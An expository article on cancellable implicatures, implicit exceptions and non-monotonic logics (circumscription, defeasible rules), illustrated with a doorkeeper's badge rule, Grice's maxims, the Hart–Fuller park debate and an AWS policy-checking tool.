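# Cancellable implicatures and non-monotonic logics for rules with implicit exceptions

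## Why classical logic cannot take back what an instruction implies

Non-monotonic logics are formal systems in which a conclusion that follows from some premises may no longer follow when more are added. Computer scientists and philosophers developed them from the late 1970s onwards, largely to model everyday reasoning, in which people draw conclusions from incomplete information and give them up when they learn more. Linguists see the same pattern in conversation. Someone who says that some of the guests have left usually conveys that others are still there, but can take this back by adding "in fact they all have" without having said anything false. The part that can be taken back is called an implicature. The speaker conveys it beyond the literal content, and the hearer infers it by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative.

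Instructions usually convey more than their words say, and their authors do not mean them to apply in every circumstance the words cover. Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, has trouble with both, and a small example shows why.

Suppose the manager of an office building tells the doorkeeper, "Admit visitors who have a badge." Ana arrives with a badge. Ben has no badge, but a member of staff is escorting him. Cy has neither a badge nor an escort. Most doorkeepers would let Ana in and turn Cy away, and they would probably turn Ben away too, although the manager's instruction covers only visitors with badges.

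For a given visitor, let B mean that the visitor has a badge, E that a member of staff is escorting the visitor, and A that the visitor is to be admitted. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the literal rule is B → A. The implied part is ¬B → ¬A, meaning that a visitor without a badge is to stay out. The manager never said this, but the doorkeeper infers it because a cooperative manager who wanted everybody let in would have had no reason to mention badges. Grice (1975) introduced the word "implicature" for such cases in *Logic and Conversation*. The features he lists include cancellability and the possibility that what a speaker says is true while what the speaker implicates is false.

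### Entailment and monotonicity

A set of premises Γ entails a sentence φ, written Γ ⊨ φ, when φ is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. Logicians call these situations the models of Γ. For a single visitor, B, E and A can each be true or false, which gives eight possible situations. The rule B → A excludes the two in which B is true and A is false, leaving six.

Entailment in this sense is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion:

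If Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊨ φ, for any sentence ψ.

John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980), a paper that helped to found the field, explains in two ways why adding a premise in classical logic never removes a conclusion. In terms of models, a new premise can only rule out situations, so whatever was true in all the original situations is true in all those that remain. In terms of proofs, a derivation that uses only the old premises is still correct after new ones are added. This is convenient in mathematics, because nobody has to recheck old theorems when somebody adds an axiom. In a non-monotonic logic, adding a premise can remove a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes these logics as an attempt to model defeasible reasoning, in which reasoners keep the right to retract what they have inferred.

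### The literal rule alone

The most cautious way to encode the manager's instruction is as B → A alone. This works for Ana, since B is true of her and A follows. For Cy, B and E are both false, and the premises allow both a situation in which he is to be admitted and one in which he is not, so they entail neither. A doorkeeper who acted only on what classical logic proves would have no grounds for stopping Cy or Ben.

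The doorkeeper could refuse anyone whose admission he cannot prove, but he would then be giving up classical logic. Many computer programs follow this sensible policy, which is known as negation as failure. It infers "¬A" from "A is not provable", and that inference is not classical. It is non-monotonic, because adding a rule that makes A provable removes the conclusion ¬A. *Non-monotonic reasoning in interpretation* places conversational implicatures among inferences of this type.

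The same gap appears in commercial software. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a tool that checks language models' answers against a company's written policies. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the tool first turns the policy document into formal rules, most of which should have if-then form. To check an answer, language models translate the question and answer into premises (such as that the employee works full-time) and claims (such as that the employee is eligible for leave), and a solver tests whether these agree with the rules. If the rules leave a claim open, as B → A leaves Cy's admission open, the tool returns SATISFIABLE, along with one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false.

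AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a policy that grants parental leave to employees with a year or more of service. An answer that grants leave to someone with three months of service comes out as INVALID, meaning that it contradicts the policy. But the answer doesn't contradict a plain "if a year of service, then leave". Nothing follows from that formula about an employee with three months of service, just as nothing follows about Cy, so the result should be SATISFIABLE. It would be INVALID only if the formula also denied leave to everybody else. Whoever wrote the example read the implicature into the rule, as most people would.

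### The implied part as a premise

Suppose the doorkeeper writes down both halves, B → A and ¬B → ¬A. Together they mean "admit a visitor if and only if they have a badge". Ana goes in and Ben and Cy stay out, so the encoding matches what the doorkeeper understood.

Later the manager adds: "Admit escorted visitors too." In symbols this is E → A. No human doorkeeper would find the addition puzzling, but for Ben the premises now give two results:

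1. Ben has no badge, so by ¬B → ¬A he is not to be admitted.
2. A member of staff is escorting Ben, so by E → A he is to be admitted.

No situation makes all the premises true. A sentence follows from the premises if it is true in every situation that satisfies them, and since there are no such situations, every sentence now follows. For example, from "Ben is to be admitted" it follows that either Ben is to be admitted or Cy owns the building. Together with "Ben is not to be admitted", this entails that Cy owns the building.

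The problem begins before Ben arrives. ¬B → ¬A is equivalent to A → B, and together with E → A this yields E → B, which means that every escorted visitor has a badge. The doorkeeper has derived a factual claim from two instructions, neither of which was about whether escorted visitors have badges, and Ben only shows that the claim is false.

Classical logic is monotonic, so adding premises never removes a conclusion. The premises entailed ¬A for Ben before the manager spoke again, so they still entail it, whatever she says. If she had said only the milder "I am not saying that the others must stay out", there would be no contradiction, because that sentence orders nobody's admission. But the doorkeeper could still add no sentence that removes the conclusion that Ben and Cy must stay out.

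The doorkeeper could cross out ¬B → ¬A by hand. That settles Ben's case but reopens Cy's, since B → A and E → A together don't determine whether somebody with neither badge nor escort may come in. The manager now implies only the narrower (¬B ∧ ¬E) → ¬A, where ∧ means "and". When she adds that couriers may come in too, the doorkeeper has to rewrite this premise again. Each rewrite requires somebody who understands the instructions, and the logic doesn't help them choose what to cross out. The AWS tool in effect leaves this job to its users. When premises or rules conflict, it returns IMPOSSIBLE, and the documentation advises users to look for the contradiction first in the input and then in the policy.

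Logicians have tried to mechanise the repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one method, dating back to Rescher and Manor in 1970, that accepts only what every largest consistent subset of the premises entails. If the facts about Ben are held fixed, there are two such subsets. One drops ¬B → ¬A and admits him; the other drops E → A and keeps him out. Both retain the literal rule B → A, as they should, and the premises no longer entail everything. But the method doesn't settle whether Ben gets in, because it ignores the fact that the manager gave E → A while the doorkeeper only inferred ¬B → ¬A.

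### The fire alarm

Suppose again that the doorkeeper has only the manager's first instruction, which doesn't mention fire alarms, and that the fire alarm is ringing when Ana arrives with her badge. B is true of Ana, so A follows, and by monotonicity A still follows when the doorkeeper adds the premise F, that the alarm is ringing. If he also adds F → ¬A, that nobody is to be admitted during an alarm, the premises about Ana become contradictory, as they did for Ben.

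The two breakdowns look alike formally, but they require us to give up different things. When the manager lets escorted visitors in, she cancels an implicature, which means she withdraws something she had only implied. The literal rule still holds, so Ana still goes in. The fire alarm is an implicit exception, a case that the rule's wording covers without mentioning it, but to which the rule is not meant to apply. Here we have to set aside the literal rule for a visitor who has done everything it requires.

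| Visitor | After "Admit visitors who have a badge" | After "Admit escorted visitors too" | While the fire alarm rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (badge) | admit, by the literal rule | admit, by the literal rule | keep out, against the literal rule |
| Ben (escort only) | keep out, by implication | admit, by the new rule | keep out |
| Cy (neither) | keep out, by implication | keep out, by implication | keep out |

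The fire exception differs from a cancelled implicature even if the manager had implied "unless there is a fire" all along. She may have, although it is more likely that fires never crossed her mind. That implicature would take something away from B → A, while the one about badges added something to it, and B → A would still be too strong as it stands. A formalism that can only withdraw implied content will therefore still admit Ana to a burning building. One that treats every later instruction as an exception to the earlier ones may stop admitting her because Ben turned up with an escort.

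### Why a list of exceptions does not help

Even if we write the fire alarm into the rule as (B ∧ ¬F) → A, the rule still needs exceptions for gas leaks, stolen badges, and a visitor who has a badge but is under a court order not to enter. McCarthy named this difficulty the qualification problem. His example is using a rowboat to cross a river, which requires that the oars and rowlocks be present, be unbroken, and fit each other. Anyone can think of another requirement to add to the list. In an earlier lecture, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) imagined a critic who demands a clause for the case in which a passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

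The list of exceptions never ends, and each entry makes the rule harder to use. Under (B ∧ ¬F) → A, Ana's badge is no longer enough to admit her. The doorkeeper must also establish that no alarm is ringing, and classical logic does not allow ¬F to be inferred merely because the premises don't establish F. Suppose the rule has ten such clauses and the doorkeeper has no information about any of the exceptions. They can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and the rule guarantees Ana's admission only in the one where all ten are absent. McCarthy makes the same complaint in his rowboat example, where the qualifications would make the rules for using the boat almost impossible to apply.

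He illustrates the point with a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. A solver proposes walking to a bridge. The puzzle mentions no bridge, but, as the solver points out, "they don't say there isn't a bridge". If bridges are ruled out, he proposes a helicopter, and when told the solution, he objects that the boat may leak. The solver is logically right. Adding that there is a bridge upstream and that the boat has a leak contradicts nothing in the text of the puzzle, yet it overturns the intended solution. That solution was therefore never a classical consequence of the text, because adding premises cannot remove a classical consequence.

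McCarthy proposes mentioning exceptions without listing them, as in "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it." For the doorkeeper this gives (B ∧ ¬P) → A, where P means that something prevents admission. McCarthy concedes that, as a statement of fact, such a sentence conveys no information, since it means only that one can use a tool unless one can't. It becomes informative when one also conjectures that the only obstacles are those the known facts imply. On an ordinary morning the doorkeeper knows of no obstacle, conjectures ¬P, and admits Ana. When the alarm rings, and he knows that alarms prevent admission (F → P), he can no longer conjecture ¬P, so A no longer follows. He does not have to rewrite any rule, and he can now add F → ¬A without contradiction.

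Somebody still has to supply F → P, because logic alone cannot establish that fires matter at doors. The doorkeeper can make exceptions that nobody wrote into the rule, but only ones he knows about. The gain is that exceptions he has not thought of no longer prevent him from applying the rule to ordinary visitors.

Probabilities might also handle implicit exceptions, since they are not monotonic in the relevant sense. Admitting a visitor may very probably be right given a badge, and very probably wrong given a badge and a fire. McCarthy's main reply is that people settle on the normal reading of a problem before they have considered bridges and sea monsters, let alone how likely they are. This is plausible as psychology, but it hardly shows that a doorkeeper could not reason with probabilities. It does show that he would need a list of possibilities to assign probabilities to, and he would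 face the qualification problem again when drawing up that list.

A logic without monotonicity can still limit which new premises overturn a conclusion. Most logicians in the field keep a weaker principle, cautious monotony, under which adding something one had already concluded never forces one to give up another conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a stronger and more disputed principle, rational monotony: a new premise can overturn a conclusion only if one had already concluded that the premise was false. Under this principle, if news of the alarm can make the doorkeeper give up the conclusion that Ana is to be admitted, he must already have concluded that no alarm was ringing. Stalnaker has offered a counterexample to the general principle, but it seems about right for this doorkeeper. Since he opened the door, he had been relying on there being no fire,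 and his conclusion about Ana depended on his assumption that he had taken every relevant fact into account.

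## What instructions imply and how the implied part is withdrawn

The doorkeeper inferred ¬B → ¬A from an instruction that does not contain it by making assumptions about the manager, so his conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions. According to Grice, people in conversation generally expect one another to follow a cooperative principle, which is to contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He sorted more specific maxims into four groups. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Relation consists of the single maxim "Be relevant", and Manner is about being clear, brief and orderly.

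Grice wrote these maxims for people exchanging information, but he admitted that this was too narrow, because people also talk to direct what others do. An order is neither true nor false, so Quality does not apply to it as it stands. The nearest equivalent is perhaps that one should not order what one does not want done. Quantity is easier to apply, and Grice extends it to practical help. If he needs four screws while mending a car, he expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. Likewise, a manager briefing a doorkeeper should tell him what he needs to know about the people who will come to the door, and leave out conditions that make no difference.

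### Working out one implicature

Hearers often grasp an implicature at once. But Grice counts it as conversational only if an argument could replace the intuition, and the doorkeeper's argument might go like this:

1. The manager told me to admit visitors who have a badge.
2. I have no reason to think that she is being uncooperative. She is telling me whom to let in, and she knows that people without badges will turn up.
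3. If she wanted everybody let in, she could have said "Admit visitors", which is shorter, and badges would have been irrelevant. So she does not want everybody without a badge let in.
4. If she wanted some of them let in, I would need to know which, and she would have told me. So she wants none of them let in.
5. She knows that I can work this out, and she has done nothing to stop me.
6. So she has implicated that visitors without a badge must stay out.

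Step 3 supports only the weak conclusion that at least some visitors without badges must stay out. To conclude in step 4 that none of them may enter, the doorkeeper has to assume that the manager has decided about every sort of visitor and has finished briefing him. If her phone rings and she walks off mid-sentence, step 3 still looks reasonable but step 4 does not. Logicians can imitate the two steps by considering only the situations in which she wants as few people let in as her words allow.

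### Suspending and contradicting

In one of Grice's examples, a man standing beside a car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by implicates that the garage is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell. The passer-by can cancel this explicitly by adding "but it's closed". The implicature can also be cancelled contextually, when the same words are used in a setting where they do not carry it. *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation* (Walczak, 2016) gives the case of a hearer who only wants to know where to find a garage, so that the speaker conveys nothing about petrol.

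The manager's implicature disappears in the same way if the doorkeeper has just asked her, "What do I do with visitors who have a badge?" She mentions badges because he did, so step 3 fails and her reply implies nothing about Ben or Cy.

Grice gives two forms of words for explicit cancellation, "but not p" and "I do not mean to imply that p". According to Åkerman (2014), in *Infelicitous Cancellation*, such a clause denies the implied content or at least suspends the speaker's commitment to it. Whether the manager denies or suspends what she implied affects whom the doorkeeper can admit. If she adds, "I am not saying the others must stay out", she suspends the implicature. The doorkeeper loses his grounds for turning away Ben and Cy but gains none for letting them in, so he will have to ask. If she adds "Admit escorted visitors too", she contradicts part of what she implied. The doorkeeper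 then admits Ben but still turns Cy away, because he can repeat step 4 using both instructions.

The suspending remark is milder than the contradicting one but withdraws more of the implicature. It also requires more of a formalism, which must block a conclusion without adding any sentence about who may come in. For the contradicting remark, the formalism must let the new sentence displace only the part of the implicature that conflicts with it.

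### Implicatures typical of instructions

The doorkeeper's inference belongs to a small family that turns up wherever people write instructions.

| Instruction | Implied part | Continuation that suspends it | Continuation that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If a parcel is urgent, ring me." | Do not ring about other parcels. | "I am not saying you can't ring about others." | "Ring me about anything that leaks, too." |
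| "You may take two biscuits." | You may not take more than two. | "I don't know whether two is the limit." | "In fact, take as many as you like." |
| "You may take tea or coffee." | You may take tea, and you may take coffee. | "I forget whether you can choose." | "The cook allows only one of them; ask her which." |
| "Guide dogs and police dogs may enter." | Other animals may not enter. | "This list is not complete." | "Cats may enter too." |

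Geis and Zwicky (1971), in *On Invited Inferences*, observed that people often hear "if p, then q" as though it also meant "if not p, then not q", which they called conditional perfection. Their example is "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars", from which most children would conclude that they'll get nothing if they don't mow it. Later researchers have doubted that the inference is as regular as Geis and Zwicky thought, and it does seem to depend on what the hearer wanted to know. A child who asked how to earn five dollars will take mowing to be the only way, whereas one who asked what mowing pays learns nothing about what he would get for washing the car. Instructions mostly answer "how" or "when" questions, such as "When should I ring you?", which is presumably why conditional perfection is so common in them.

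Inferring "not q" from "if p, then q" and "not p" is a fallacy in classical logic. But a hearer who makes this inference may have understood the speaker correctly, as long as he remembers that he supplied one of the premises himself.

Number words imply different things in permissions and requirements. "You may take two biscuits" literally permits two and leaves open whether the guest may take a third. Permission to take three would be stronger, since anyone who may take three may take two. The guest infers that two is the limit because a host who wanted to allow three would have said so. "Visitors must show two documents" is a weaker demand than "Visitors must show three documents", so the doorkeeper may infer that visitors need not show three, but not that they are forbidden to. It would be absurd to turn someone away for showing three. Someone translating instructions into formulas therefore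 cannot treat "two" the same way everywhere. Linguists still disagree about whether number words literally mean "at least" or "exactly". If they mean "exactly", the upper limit would not be an implicature.

A guest who is told "you may take tea or coffee" will think that he can choose either, but standard logics of permission don't support that inference. If ◇T means "you may take tea" and ◇C means "you may take coffee", then ◇(T ∨ C), where ∨ means "or", is equivalent in these logics to ◇T ∨ ◇C. This guarantees only that at least one of the drinks is permitted. Kamp's *Free Choice Permission* (1973) made the guest's inference a standard problem.

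The obvious repair, a rule that ◇(T ∨ C) entails both ◇T and ◇C, would make permission to do one thing entail permission to do anything. Taking tea is one way of taking tea or coffee, so ◇T entails ◇(T ∨ C). By the new rule, ◇T then entails ◇C, and C could stand for any action. Kamp looked instead at what people do when they give permission. They lift a prohibition, and someone who permits tea or coffee lifts it for each.

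Later accounts derive the free choice in Grice's manner. On the version in Kratzer and Shimoyama's *Indeterminate Pronouns* (2002), the guest asks himself why the host did not just say "You may take tea". If she had, he would have concluded that he could not have coffee, and she evidently wanted to avoid that. She avoided "You may take coffee" for the same reason, so he infers that she means to exclude neither drink.

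Negation supports this account. "You may not take tea or coffee" forbids both drinks. If the positive sentence literally meant that the guest may take tea and may take coffee, its negation would mean only that at least one drink is forbidden, and the other might still be allowed. However, free choice is unusually hard to suspend. "You may take tea or coffee, but I am not saying you may take coffee" is baffling. The implied choice goes away only if the host says he doesn't know which drink is allowed, or sends the guest to somebody who does.

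**Lists.** Under the legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, naming one thing excludes others. If a notice admits guide dogs and police dogs, readers infer that other animals must stay out, because whoever wrote the notice would have listed them if they were allowed. This is step 4 of the doorkeeper's argument, and it again assumes that the writer considered the other cases and left them out on purpose. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003), the US Supreme Court accordingly limited the maxim to omissions that appear deliberate. Drafters who want to prevent the inference write "including but not limited to".

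The maxim also applies to lists of exceptions, so writing them down is riskier than it looks. Each exception listed weakens the case for those left out. For example, "Admit visitors who have a badge, except during a fire" suggests that there are no other exceptions, which gives the doorkeeper slightly more reason to let people in during a gas leak than if the instruction had listed no exceptions.

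### Can speakers always take it back?

Grice thought that all conversational implicatures can be cancelled, but he did not claim that everything cancellable is an implicature. In one of his examples, which Walczak recalls, everyone knows that Macbeth was hallucinating, so we can safely say that he saw Banquo, even though Grice took it to be part of the meaning of "see" that the thing seen is there.

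*Are All Conversational Implicatures Cancellable?* (Weiner 2006) argues that some are not. In its best-known example, Alice, who is obviously able-bodied, sprawls across two seats on a crowded train while Sarah stands. Sarah says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room for someone else, implicating that Alice should make room. She adds, "Not that you should make room, I'm just curious." This has the form of a cancellation, but Alice will hear it as more sarcasm, and Sarah is still telling her, even more rudely, to make room.

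Blome-Tillmann (2008), in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*, accepts the example and answers it with two others, both set on a spaceship. In one, a tractor beam has thrown Alice across the command chairs, where a crew member must sit to activate the shields by hand. Sarah, advising by radio, says the same words about being curious and means them literally, so the implicature is contextually cancellable. In the other, Sarah is secretly testing whether a beam can pin Alice to her seat. Alice takes the question as a request and asks why she should move. Sarah apologises, explicitly cancels the implicature by saying that she did not mean to imply that, and explains the test.

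Blome-Tillmann therefore weakens Grice's claim. If a sentence carries an implicature in one context, there is some context, not necessarily the same one, in which it carries the implicature and the speaker can explicitly cancel it. This is probably true, and it is enough for philosophers who want to know what kind of content they are dealing with. It is less useful to a doorkeeper, who needs to know whether the manager has just cancelled what she implied rather than whether someone could cancel it in another context.

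Colonna Dahlman, in *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable* (2013), denies that the train case is a counterexample. The paper argues that speakers implicate things intentionally, so cancelling must also be intentional and done by the same speaker, and Sarah never intended to cancel anything. This seems right about Sarah, and it matters for instructions because they often have several authors. On this view, if the head of security, and not the manager, tells the doorkeeper to admit escorted visitors, she has given an instruction that competes with the manager's implicature rather than cancelling it. The doorkeeper then needs to know which of them outranks the other.

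Åkerman questions another assumption behind the test, that a cancellation has failed if the result sounds wrong. Suppose someone predicts that Stephen King will win next year's Nobel Prize, and a friend replies, "Sure, and 2+2=5." The friend implicates that the prediction is wildly implausible. If he then says that King probably will win, he successfully cancels the implicature, but the result sounds wrong because his first remark is now only a false claim about arithmetic. Sarah's addition on the train is the reverse case, since it sounds fine but cancels nothing.

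Instructions provide milder examples of what Åkerman describes. If a manager said, "Admit visitors who have a badge. Admit visitors who have no badge, too," a doorkeeper would wonder why she mentioned badges at all. But a sensible doorkeeper would still admit visitors without badges, despite the odd wording.

Macagno (2023), in *Practical (un)cancellability*, distinguishes theoretical from practical cancellability. An implicature is theoretically cancellable if the speaker can deny it without contradicting what she said, and practically cancellable only if she can defend the withdrawal as reasonable. In one of his examples, a man asked how many children he has replies, "Three – and in fact I have four." He has not contradicted himself, because anyone with four children has three, but he would have trouble defending the answer in an official declaration of family status.

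Macagno is mainly interested in advertising law. American customers sued Barilla over pasta whose label read "Italy's #1 brand of pasta" and carried a version of the Italian flag. Barilla made the pasta in Iowa and New York, and other statements on the packaging indicated its American origin. In theory, those statements cancelled what the label implied, but the customers still argued that the label misled them.

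A manager can do much the same by telling the doorkeeper to admit visitors who have a badge and putting the permission for escorted visitors on page 40 of a handbook. She has cancelled the implicature, but she can hardly blame him for turning Ben away. Most formal encodings do not distinguish a permission buried in a handbook from one stated alongside the instruction, because every premise in the set counts, however hard it is to find.

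Some contents cannot be cancelled because they follow logically from what the speaker said. If someone asks whether anybody has ever put the shot more than 24 metres, the answer "Hannah has" conveys that somebody has, and the speaker cannot take this back while standing by the answer. Zakkou (2025), in *Entailed conversational implicatures*, reports that most scholars in the debate count such contents as implicatures and exempt them from the cancellability test. Zakkou objects that this counts too much as implicature. By the same reasoning, someone who is asked whether Hannah took the exam and replies that she failed it would implicate that she took it, which philosophers usually classify as a presupposition. Anyone encoding instructions can leave out a separate, withdrawable premise for whatever the literal rule entails, because it already follows from the rule.

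A harder dispute concerns enrichments, which hearers supply to complete or narrow what a speaker says. Allott (2018), in *Conversational Implicature*, defines implicatures as not contributing to the direct content of an utterance, but enrichments do contribute to it. If somebody asks whether Karen is ready to leave for the airport and is told "Karen is ready", Allott takes the speaker to have said that she is ready to leave.

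Walczak sets out two arguments, which he traces to Capone and Burton-Roberts, that speakers cannot cancel enrichments. The first is that the conversation does not make sense without the enrichment, so cancelling it brings back the gap it filled. The second is that a speaker who intends to convey that Karen is ready to leave cannot also intend to convey that she is not, and cannot undo the intention once the hearer has recognised it.

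Walczak replies that both arguments misunderstand the test. He sees cancellation as a thought experiment that linguists perform, not something that happens in conversations. "Tom and Jane are married, but not to each other" contains no contradiction, which is enough to show that "to each other" is not part of the meaning of "Tom and Jane are married". The test does not depend on what speakers intended or whether the conversation would still make sense.

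This saves the test for linguists, but managers do withdraw what they have implied, and the argument about intentions shows that such a withdrawal is ambiguous. When the manager says that she is not telling the others to stay out, she may be clarifying that she never meant to imply it, in which case the doorkeeper misunderstood her. Or she may have changed her mind, and he understood her correctly at the time. Either way, he treats Ben the same from now on. But whether he made a mistake when he turned Ben away this morning depends on which it was, and a logic that only computes what follows from the present premises cannot record the difference.

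### Exceptions that nobody stated

In the cases so far, the literal rule stayed intact when the implied part was withdrawn. With implicit exceptions, it does not. The standard example comes from legal philosophy. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which judges cannot decide by the meaning of the words alone.

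Lon Fuller replied in the same year, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but most people would doubt that the rule was meant to cover memorials. Fuller concluded that readers have to consider what a rule is for even when its words seem clear.

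He made the point again with a rule against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger whose train is late nods off sitting upright on a bench at three in the morning. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has broken the rule if we go by its words alone.

The word "vehicle" may or may not cover bicycles, but it does cover Fuller's truck and an ambulance that drives into the park to fetch someone who has collapsed, a case that often comes up in later discussions. The truck and the ambulance are therefore implicit exceptions. Grice's theory does not obviously account for them, since the implicatures in the table above only add to the literal content. Zakkou notes that speakers also convey some implicatures instead of the literal content, for example when they exaggerate. But a town council that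 puts up a sign reading "No vehicles in the park" is not exaggerating in any ordinary sense.

Let V mean that something is a vehicle, M that it is an ambulance answering an emergency, and K that it must be kept out of the park. The literal rule appears to be V → K, but there are at least three ways to explain why the ambulance may still enter.

Perhaps the council only implied that the rule applies to every vehicle. "No vehicles in the park" would then work like "Dogs have four legs", which remains true although some dogs have three. Readers infer that the rule has no exceptions because they expect the council would have mentioned any. When an ambulance needs to enter in an emergency, the context cancels that inference. Ordinary usage gives this view some support, since "No vehicles in the park, but ambulances are fine" sounds natural, whereas "No vehicle whatsoever may enter the park, but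 ambulances are fine" sounds like a change of mind.

The difficulty is that if the rule's literal content does not apply to every vehicle, it does not settle the case of any particular one. A driver who leaves his car on the lawn could then argue that he had violated only what the council implied, not what it said. A judge would be very unlikely to accept this defence.

Such an encoding cannot have V → K as a premise. It must instead assume separately of each vehicle that it has to stay out, so that dropping the assumption for an ambulance leaves it in place for the cars. Facts as well as statements must be able to remove an assumption, because an ambulance can arrive without anyone stating that it is an exception.

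**Context restricted the literal content from the start.** Walczak gives the example "Ramona has nothing to wear". The speaker is saying that Ramona has nothing suitable for a wedding, which can be true even if she owns many clothes. In the same way, "vehicle" on the sign might mean a vehicle in ordinary use. This explains Fuller's truck well, because a truck on a pedestal no longer transports anyone. On this reading, the rule never covered the truck, so the patriots don't need an exception.

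Classical logic can express the restricted rule as (V ∧ O) → K, with O for "in ordinary use", but somebody still has to decide when O is true. If O abbreviates a list of circumstances, the qualification problem returns. If it means "of the kind the council had in mind", nobody can establish it for a given car without asking the council. In practice the park keeper will assume O unless he knows of something unusual about the vehicle. That is still a non-monotonic inference, but he now makes it when deciding what the rule says rather than when applying it.

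The council could, it seems, have excluded memorials without thinking about them. When someone says that there is no beer left, nobody takes him to be talking about the beer in other people's houses, even though he hasn't thought about that beer either.

**The literal rule is defeated.** On this account the rule means what it appears to mean and applies to the ambulance, but something more important overrides it. The evidence is that the driver should still take the shortest way across the grass and leave as soon as she can, whereas nobody expects the patriots to remove their truck as soon as they can. Her remaining duties are easy to explain if the rule against vehicles still binds her to some extent.

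The encoding then needs both V → K and M → ¬K. In classical logic, these would produce a contradiction about the ambulance, as the premises about Ben did. Both must therefore be rules that can be overridden, and the encoding must specify which one prevails. It should also record that the overridden rule applied, or it will have no basis for the driver's remaining duties. Sometimes a consideration blocks a rule's conclusion without establishing the opposite, and defeasible logics represent this with a special kind of rule called a defeater.

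Defeat is the better account of the ambulance and restriction of the truck, so there is little reason to expect one account to cover every exception. Ana's case during the fire alarm is closer to the ambulance, since the doorkeeper who keeps her outside owes her at least an explanation. Encoding the truck as a case of defeat would imply that the patriots break the rule for a good cause, when they don't break it at all.

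The choice of account also affects how later amendments are understood. Suppose the council adds the words "including ambulances" to the sign. If the rule's generality was only implied, the council has now made it explicit for ambulances, and an emergency can no longer cancel it. If context had restricted the rule, the council has widened it. But if the rule covered ambulances all along and was overridden by something more important, the new words add no case to it. They make sense only as a decision that the rule should prevail in this conflict, so an encoder has to change which rule takes priority, because adding another premise that ambulances must stay out would change nothing.

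## Calculating implicatures with minimal models

Encoding the ambulance as a case of defeat requires somebody to decide which of two rules prevails. The doorkeeper can work out the implicature about badges without that decision, by assuming that the manager wants as few people let in as her words allow. McCarthy's circumscription is a general method for this kind of reasoning. It takes the situations in which a sentence is true and keeps those in which a chosen predicate holds of as few things as possible. McCarthy mainly wanted to minimise obstacles, such as leaks in a boat. The doorkeeper minimises the predicate "is to be admitted".

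Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz define the operation in *Non-monotonic reasoning in interpretation*:

circ(φ, P) = {w ∈ ⟦φ⟧ | ¬∃v ∈ ⟦φ⟧ : v <ₚ w}

Here φ is the sentence, P is the predicate, ⟦φ⟧ is the set of situations in which φ is true, and w and v are situations in that set. v <ₚ w means that everything that has P in v also has it in w, and something has P in w but not in v. So circ(φ, P) contains every situation in ⟦φ⟧ except those that can be made smaller with respect to P while φ stays true. Logicians call the situations in circ(φ, P) minimal models. Anything true in all the minimal models but not in all of ⟦φ⟧ is an implicature.

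Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy are the only visitors, and the doorkeeper knows who has a badge and who has an escort. The situations then differ only in who is to be admitted. If only Ana has a badge, "Admit visitors who have a badge" holds in four of them: Ana alone, Ana and Ben, Ana and Cy, or all three. The first is the only minimal model, because each of the others admits Ana and someone else, so Ben and Cy must stay out.

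When the manager adds "and escorted visitors", only two situations remain, one in which Ana and Ben go in and one in which all three do. The smaller is now minimal, so Ben goes in and Cy still stays out. The doorkeeper needs no separate step to cancel his earlier conclusion about Ben, because he recalculates from what the manager literally said. "Ben is to stay out" was never one of his premises, so her addition does not contradict them.

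The result depends on what else may differ between the situations the doorkeeper compares, and the definition above lets everything differ. If he has not yet looked at a fourth visitor, Dee, he would conclude that she has no badge, because that keeps the list of people to admit short. Schulz and van Rooij (2005), in *Pragmatic Meaning and Non-monotonic Reasoning*, use a stricter order, which compares two situations only if they agree on everything except P. A situation in which Dee has a badge is then no longer compared with one in which she has none, so the doorkeeper concludes only that she is to be admitted if and only if she has a badge, an inference known as conditional perfection. Schulz and van Rooij derive it in the same way for the answer "Yes, if John doesn't realize that she is bluffing" to the question whether Mary will win.

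They also give McCarthy's own version, which is a formula rather than a set of situations:

φ ∧ ¬∃P′(φ[P′/P] ∧ P′ ⊂ P)

In this formula, φ[P′/P] is φ with P′ in place of P, so the formula means that φ is true and would not be true of any smaller P′. It quantifies over sets of things as well as things, so reasoning with it takes a lot of computation. In 1984 Groenendijk and Stokhof, while studying answers to questions, arrived at almost the same formula, apparently without knowing of McCarthy's. They called the result exhaustive interpretation, because the answer "John and Mary" to "Who passed?" usually names everyone who passed. According to Schulz and van Rooij, Johan van Benthem was the first to notice the resemblance, in 1989.

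The method handles several familiar cases well. For example, it interprets "Alice or Bob", as an answer to "Who passed?", to mean that exactly one of them passed and nobody else did. But somebody has to choose which predicate to minimise, and a poor choice gives absurd results. If the manager says only "Don't admit couriers" and the doorkeeper minimises "is to be admitted", he will let nobody in. Schulz and van Rooij discuss the same problem with the answer "Not John", which would imply that nobody passed. One could instead minimise the people who failed, which would imply that everybody but John passed. But most of their informants drew neither conclusion and took the speaker to know only that John hadn't passed.

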